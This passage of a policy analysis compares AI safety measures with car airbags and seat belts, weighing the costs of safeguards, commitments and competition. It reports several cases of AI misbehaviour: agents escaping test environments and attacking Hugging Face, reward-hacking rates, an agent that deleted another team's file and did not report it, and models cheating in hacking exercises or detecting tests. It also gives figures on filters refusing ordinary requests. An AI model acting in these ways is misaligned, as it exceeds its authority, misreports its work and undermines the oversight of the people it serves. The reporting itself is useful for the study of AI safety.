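The published figures are better for filters that block dangerous requests, and most come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper by its researchers from early 2025, reported that a set of filters added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to answer users and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. A year later Anthropic described a redesigned system that added about 1 percent to the computing and refused 0.05 percent of ordinary requests. Anthropic made these measurements itself, on models older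 than Fable, and the averages don't show how much the effect varies between users. A biologist or a security engineer will run into such filters far more often than someone writing a cover letter.

The drop is still large. Anthropic saved computing by running its compute-intensive checks on fewer conversations. As with airbags, the safeguard's early cost was a poor guide to its later cost.

Controls can also be stricter than necessary at the start. In July 2026 OpenAI stopped its staff from using a model built for very long tasks, after the model took actions nobody had authorized. OpenAI then replayed some of those situations with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the misbehavior and missed only cases that OpenAI judged minor. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI made the first version of these controls deliberately conservative and adjusted them once limited use had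 resumed. OpenAI did not publish how much work the controls wrongly interrupted, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were worth it.

That summer Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had escaped test environments run by an outside partner, which had misconfigured the network isolation. According to 北京商报, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the setup of some training environments and paused non-essential training. The figure of 150 comes from a single secondary account. If it is right, the main thing Anthropic gave up was probably the products those engineers would otherwise have built.

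### One model sold in two forms

Anthropic's most expensive choice may have been to withhold a finished model from general release. In early April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a handful of organizations because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On June 9, it released two versions of a successor. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards against hacking and questions about sensitive biology, while Mythos 5 went to selected groups without some of those limits.

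The arrangement has lasted through two updates. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification program.

Both forms cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The September versions had cost $10 and $50, judging by the Fable 5.1 prices in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The safeguards evidently did not stop Anthropic from cutting its prices by a fifth. Anthropic also doesn't charge extra for Mythos, the less restricted model, so it has no obvious financial reason to push customers toward it.

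The cost of the arrangement depends on the alternative. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone without safeguards, it would have saved on computing and engineering, started general sales two months earlier and kept the customers who now find Fable too restrictive. If it had kept withholding the model, it would have lost nearly all the sales. The filters add a cost to every request, but most of the model's revenue depends on them, because a general release without them would not have met the company's own standards.

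日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI similarly offers stronger hacking and biology capabilities only to defenders and researchers it has vetted, through programs called Daybreak and Rosalind.

### Promises the companies loosened

While they added safeguards, the companies also weakened some of their written promises. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and its announcement said that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, then announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's reason was that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much its own precautions could achieve.

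Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 likewise said that Google might follow its protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones.

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In the third version, released in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause alone and separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

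The argument has some force, because if a rival is already selling a model that helps people build weapons, keeping a similar model off the market protects few people. But a clause like OpenAI's lets the least careful company lower the standard for others. Each company also judges for itself whether the risk it adds is small, and several could each conclude that it is even if the total is large. Unlike the carmakers in Judge Leventhal's 1973 emissions case, the AI companies had no regulator that could bind their rivals, which is why they wrote these clauses.

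The wording of the companies' frameworks poorly predicted what they did next. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview less than two months after dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, and OpenAI paused twice under a framework that already had the clause about rivals. California now requires large developers to publish a justification when they change their frameworks, but doesn't stop them from weakening those frameworks.

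In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again, this time to cover more of the training process. Most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that a company should have to document its safety before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally with a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", which is weaker than a promise not to train without one.

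### What prompted each measure

The companies' own explanations are a starting point, but in every case something else was also pushing in the same direction:

| Measure | Reason the company gave | Other possible pressures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Legal claims over the attack |
| OpenAI's second pause | The escape of September 20 | A Senate investigation, resignations and public warnings from former researchers |
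| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | Concerns among its researchers | A White House meeting with AI executives the next day |
| Anthropic's transfer of engineers | Escapes during outside tests | Public alarm over OpenAI's incidents |
| Limited access to Mythos | The risk of misuse | Liability, government action and publicity |

The evidence is strongest for incidents as the reason developers took these measures. OpenAI paused twice, each time within days or weeks of an escape, and its new controls addressed the specific failures. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had monitored its riskiest training runs but not every run that used tools. In August, according to Axios, Anthropic was still arguing that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic cut back some of its training after finding escapes of its own.

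An incident explains when a company pauses better than it explains why. When a company's software breaks into someone else's computers, the company has a safety problem, a legal problem and an embarrassment, and a pause addresses all three. The September escape is better evidence of motive because it did little harm. The agent only asked a chatbot a question, and OpenAI considered the escape less serious than the earlier cases. The company still stopped for 11 days, which suggests it was responding to a warning about its controls and not only to damage. But senators were investigating the company by then, and another serious escape would have hurt it far more than in July.

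Staff pressure probably mattered too. At a company meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of OpenAI and rival laboratories voluntarily pausing together. Siddiqui links this to employees' resignations, former researchers' warnings and the security disclosures. OpenAI cited its researchers' concerns to explain the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. Frontier developers depend on a small number of people whom competitors would gladly hire, so a threat to resign is more serious for these companies than it was for General Motors. But outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers overruled the managers or the managers already agreed with them.

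Existing law is a weaker explanation for these measures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties some of its practices to the California and EU laws, so those are not purely voluntary. But the framework mainly covers released models and some internal uses in which a model might get around human oversight, so stopping a training run goes well beyond it. Fear of future laws or lawsuits may have contributed, though the law can also discourage caution. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down helped trigger an antitrust suit, because competitors who agree to hold back may be breaking the rules against collusion.

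Little evidence suggests that customers forced any of these decisions. In September, Axios described new safeguards for businesses as part of a trend toward answering customers' concerns, but those safeguards came with a product Anthropic was already selling. No large customer is known to have demanded a pause or the restrictions on Mythos.

Conviction is the hardest motive to establish. Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*), but a speech requires little sacrifice. The April restriction on Mythos Preview is better evidence. It came three months before the attack on Hugging Face and two months before the Commerce Department's export order, and it kept a model with obvious commercial value from nearly all of Anthropic's customers. It also brought Anthropic what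 *Behold Mythos!* calls months of headlines about the model's extraordinary capabilities. Anthropic may have sincerely feared misuse and also welcomed the attention, and only its internal records could show whether it would have held the model back without the publicity.

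## Whether competition would push AI developers toward costly safety measures

Competition pushed carmakers to install airbags around 1990 but not in the 1970s, though the device worked much the same way. By 1990 a company stood to gain more by installing airbags and lose more by leaving them out. Adding up such gains and losses is a rough way to judge whether competition would also push AI developers toward costly safety measures.

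### When a safety measure pays

A company that cares only about profit will adopt a safety measure if:

profit from sales won + penalties and lawsuits avoided > cost of the measure + profit from sales lost

Sales won include the extra revenue from customers who will pay more for a safer product. Sales lost include those to customers who leave because the product has become more expensive or less useful, or because a rival's came out first. The condition leaves out pressure from staff and sincere fear of causing harm, so it tests only the influence that customers and the law could have.

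The figures below are invented. A carmaker sells a million cars a year and is considering a $300 airbag. An AI developer takes in $10 billion a year and is considering a safeguard that would delay each new model by two months.

| Invented figures, in millions of dollars a year | Airbag | AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from sales won | 60 | 300 |
| Penalties and lawsuits avoided | 10 | 200 |
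| Cost of the measure | 300 | 400 |
| Profit from sales lost | 50 | 800 |
| Effect on profit | −280 | −700 |

On these figures, neither company acts. But suppose car buyers learn what an airbag does, and the profit from the extra sales it brings rises from $60 million to $400 million. The airbag then adds a net $60 million to profit, although the device and the law are the same.

If buyers are only partly convinced and the figure is $250 million, the carmaker would still lose $90 million. A deadline can then change the decision. If the law requires some kind of automatic restraint in every car and the cheapest costs $100, the carmaker has to spend $100 million anyway. The airbag then costs only $200 million more, and it adds $10 million to profit compared with installing the cheapest restraint. Chrysler reasoned in much the same way when it chose airbags it could advertise over belts that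 few people wanted.

The AI safeguard is harder to justify commercially because most of the harm it prevents would fall on outsiders. Suppose it cuts the yearly chance of an accident that would do $200 billion of damage from 2 percent to 1 percent, preventing an average of $2 billion of harm a year (0.01 × $200 billion). Even if courts held the developer liable for all the damage, it might be able to pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt. It would then value the safeguard at $200 million a year (0.01 × $20 billion), the figure in the table. The developer would therefore lose $700 million by adopting the safeguard, even though the harm prevented is greater than the safeguard's cost and the lost sales combined.

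Informing buyers helps less with AI safety measures than it did with airbags, because customers mostly pay to protect themselves. Even if a trusted rating doubled the profit from added sales to $600 million, the developer would still be $400 million short of covering the cost.

An enforced deadline for all developers would help more. Customers could no longer switch to a rival that had skipped the delay, so the developer's lost profit from missed sales might fall from $800 million to $100 million. The safeguard would also win it no sales, because every rival would have one too. The rule would cost the developer $300 million a year, less than half of what it would lose by acting alone.

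A developer that broke the rule while its rivals obeyed would gain about $700 million, so the expected penalty must exceed that to deter violations. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far too small. The European Union's fine of 3 percent of turnover would come to $300 million, which is also too small, but the European Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market could be enough.

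Business customers may care more about safety than these figures assume. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to firms, which bear some of the costs when the AI is unsafe. A safer model saves the firms money, so the developer can charge them more. The paper finds that competition among the firms generally increases investment in safety. This is a good argument about failures that customers pay for, such as an agent deleting their files, but it doesn't apply to harm that neither the developer nor its customers pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, makes the related point that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

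### The case that a careful newcomer raises standards

A company entering a market may find a safety measure more attractive than an incumbent does, because it needs a reputation and has little existing business to protect. If it wins customers by being safer, incumbents that do nothing start to lose sales. A newcomer can also weaken incumbents' claim that a standard is impossible to meet, as Honda did with its low-emission engine.

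Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, made a version of this argument. The company's leaders have said that a developer focused on safety has to build frontier models itself to study them and influence how others build theirs. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, calls the effect he hopes for a "race to the top".

Safety frameworks are the best evidence that rivals have followed Anthropic. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI published its own that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, noted that many companies now had one. Later in 2025, California made frameworks compulsory for large developers, so a voluntary practice became law, much as stability control did in cars.

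The order of publication doesn't prove that the others were copying Anthropic. Governments were also asking for such documents, and companies promised them at an international summit in Seoul the same month Google DeepMind published its framework. Writing a framework is also a small sacrifice compared with a two-month delay, so a company's willingness to write one is little evidence that it would accept the delay.

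Influence also ran in the other direction, since all three companies later loosened their frameworks with less careful rivals in mind.

Rivals have cooperated in other inexpensive ways. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and shared the results. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* called this a rare collaboration. Anthropic checked OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things.

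Both companies have adopted a more expensive measure, reserving their strongest hacking and biology capabilities for customers they have vetted. Anthropic may have set an example when it withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, but both companies faced the same danger and could have reached the same answer independently.

Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that American AI needs a "Volvo moment". Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, when the industry believed that safety did not sell, and let other carmakers use the design. Its reputation for safety later helped make Volvo one of the world's best-known car brands.

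But if rivals can copy a safety technique for free, the company that paid to develop it gains less. Arbel, a law professor, wants the government to make up the difference with research subsidies, public contracts, prizes and tax credits for customers who use certified AI. In the invented example, a 10 percent credit would be worth $1 billion a year to the developer's customers. If the developer could capture most of this through higher prices and extra sales, it would cover the $700 million shortfall.

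The credit would cost taxpayers $1 billion a year for one company's customers. Someone would also have to certify which models are safe, and Arbel concedes that AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point belt. Discounts have a mixed record in cars, and did little to sell airbags in the 1970s.

### The case that newcomers lower standards

A newcomer can also make caution more expensive, because it gives customers somewhere else to go while a careful company is testing its model.

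Economists have studied this with models of a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes several. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed. Fudenberg and Koh studied two companies that would both suffer from the same disaster. The companies could go on racing forever if the risk was low, but not if it was high. Companies that could hide their models' capabilities found it harder to keep to a slower pace, which suggests that a secretive newcomer would be especially disruptive.

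*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* identifies three obstacles to slowing down. A developer values the future less than the present, ignores the danger to others, and wants to beat its rivals. Only the last depends on having rivals, so even a company with no competitors might move too fast.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race in which they chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster but added to the player's own risk. Falling behind drove players toward unsafe choices, which is a reason to worry about newcomers, since they usually start behind. The players were individuals in a simplified game, without a company's lawyers or reputation. But the game was also milder than a real race in that players who took risks endangered only themselves, not the public.

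Social media is a real example. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that TikTok's arrival pressured its competitors to fill their feeds with more recommended content. They say these companies have arguably paid too little attention to safety.

Newcomers could also undercut careful companies on price, but by less than before, because Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests now add little to computing costs. Losing time is a greater problem. When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, no rule required its competitors to pause too.

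Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to keep safe. The developer cannot monitor how people use them, and users can retrain them to remove safeguards. Nor can the developer recall every copy of a model, as a carmaker can recall a car with a dangerous airbag. Open-weight models also give other developers less reason to withhold their own models, because withholding a model achieves less when a similar one is free.

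Some researchers conclude that only common rules can solve the problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, as saying the industry will not escape the trap without rules that apply "uniformly and fairly". Honda's case supports common rules more than it supports relying on newcomers, because Honda designed its engine to meet limits Congress had already set.

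### Gray Swan's cheating tests

On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models perform on its 17 safety tests. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured how often each model cheated. It keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them.

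*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

The cheating rates varied enormously:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
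| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The ranking does not show that newcomers are less careful. Anthropic, founded in 2021, did well and xAI, founded in 2023, did badly, but the worst result came from Google, one of the oldest and richest companies in the field. That result was for a model from Flash, Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so it may reflect the kind of product more than the company's age.

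Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. This is plausible for cheating, because an agent that deletes a colleague's file or fakes a result harms the business paying for it, so businesses have a reason to look for agents with low scores. Developers had a reason to reduce cheating even before the tracker existed, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent with Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Opus 5.5.

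Customers have much less reason to care about some of the other scores. The tracker also measures how often a single attack gets a model to help with biological weapons. The rate was 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. An accounting firm gains almost nothing by choosing the model with the lower rate, though the difference could matter a lot to everyone else. Ratings can move buyers only toward safety they want for themselves, unless governments or large customers make a good score a condition of doing business.

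### Whether ratings could work as they do for cars

*The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) proposed an independent testing body for AI modeled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Frazier, a law professor, says the institute's crash ratings have influenced how companies design cars and which cars people buy. The ratings began too late to explain why airbags became common, but they could have encouraged later improvements.

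Gray Swan's scores are less precise than they look in the table. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the model may not be much better than Gemini 4 Neon. The ranking also changes with the hazard. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best. Attackers who could try 15 different attacks broke through in 2.3 and 2.5 percent of cases, compared with 94.3 percent for an open-weight model from Nvidia.

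Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in hacking exercises with earlier models from the companies that did well on Gray Swan's test. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an automated monitor reviewed everything each model did and flagged actions that broke the rules, though nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI treats its counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases. All the frontier models it tested tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. A buyer who saw only one of these tests could misjudge how an agent would behave in other work.

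Buyers also need to trust the tester. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models came first in the cheating test. These ties don't mean the results are wrong, and Gray Swan publishes its data. But the highway safety institute had a stronger claim to trust because it was funded by insurers, who pay when cars crash. Frazier suggested that insurers might fund a similar body for AI if a market for AI insurance developed.

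Even a perfect score would cover only part of what makes an AI system safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares today's AI industry with the carmakers Ralph Nader criticized in 1965, who blamed crashes on reckless drivers. The paper argues that safety depends on the whole system, including the people who run it and the pressures on them. Boeing, for example, told regulators that a component of its 737 MAX-8 had worked well in a military aircraft. But it behaved differently in the new plane, pilots did not know about the differences, and a series of fatal crashes followed. A model that behaves well in Gray Swan's scenarios could similarly fail once it is connected to a company's own software and given more authority.

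### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Airbags had commercial advantages that many AI safeguards lack. The person who bought an airbag was often the person it saved. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, a blog post on The Third Bit, argues that markets fail to provide safety when buyers cannot judge a hidden risk. By the early 1990s, though, many car buyers were willing to pay for airbags, so the post goes too far in suggesting that they never chose safety. But those buyers had heard from people who walked away from crashes. Nobody could give a similar testimonial for a safeguard that prevented an epidemic, because nobody would know who had been saved.

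Airbags were also easier to test than AI models are. Regulators needed years to specify a good crash dummy, but a car behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that AI models can often detect when they are being tested, so a test may understate the harm they would do in ordinary use.

The greatest difference between airbags and AI may be the chance to correct mistakes. Investigators could examine each death caused by an airbag and see what had gone wrong, and these deaths fell sharply within a few years. If the first serious AI failure killed millions of people, developers might have no comparable period in which to learn.

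Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about this. They argue that an AI system has to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so its faults should appear while they can do little damage. They describe catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, as speculative.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits both views. Its agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently without killing anyone, and the company tightened its controls after this warning. But the agents escaped during an internal test, before any customer had decided to trust the model with important work, so customers' caution could not have prevented the attack.

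Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why competition may improve safety more in some parts of the AI industry than in others. When a car's design causes a crash, the fault is fairly easy to trace and the maker's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, so social media companies face less pressure. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. A robot that injures a worker is similar to a car in this respect, while a chatbot that gradually changes what millions of people believe is closer to social media.

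### Safety rules that come too early

Frazier has also used cars to argue against hasty regulation. In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Frazier and Adam Thierer blame safety advocates, unions, trial lawyers and insurers for defeating two 2017 bills that would have helped driverless cars spread. More than 278,000 people died on American roads between 2018 and 2024. Frazier and Thierer describe an "invisible graveyard" of people who die because a useful technology arrives late, and they fear a mass of state AI laws will have the same effect.

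They are right that delay can kill, but the figure of 278,000 is a poor measure of how many deaths this particular delay caused. They admit that the bills would not have prevented all of those deaths, but they don't estimate how many the bills would have prevented. If driverless cars had done 1 percent of all driving in those years without a single fatal crash, they would have prevented roughly 2,800 deaths. The bills' failure also did not ban the cars, and companies still had to make the technology work.

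The airbag record supports both sides of this argument. The delay in introducing airbags led to at least 10,000 deaths, by a cautious estimate. But the federal crash test also encouraged airbags so powerful that they killed children, which is the kind of harm that critics of premature rules worry about.

For AI, the answer depends on which benefits a delay postpones and which harms it prevents. Suppose, again with invented figures, that new AI models lead to treatments that save 100,000 lives a year. Delaying those treatments by two months would result in about 17,000 deaths. If the delay also cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, it would save lives on balance only if the catastrophe would kill more than 1.7 million people. People who agree on this arithmetic can still reach opposite conclusions about the delay if some think such a catastrophe is possible and others consider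 it science fiction.

Bommasani and colleagues use seat belts to argue that safety and innovation need not conflict. NHTSA estimates that belts have saved over 8,900 lives a year in the past four decades. Belts don't stop a car from taking people where they want to go, and they didn't make cars unaffordable or American carmakers less competitive. Their report describes a federal requirement that took effect in 1968 after industry opposition, but it does not mention that the major carmakers had made front lap belts standard by 1964, so the rule partly required what they were already doing.

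The report acknowledges that AI changes much faster than cars did and crosses borders more easily. People can also reduce their own risk in a car by wearing a seat belt, but they cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

The seat belt is also an unusually easy case because it costs little and leaves the car as useful as before. Some AI safeguards come close, such as Anthropic's redesigned filters, which rarely refuse ordinary requests. Others may remove something customers pay for, such as an agent's persistence.
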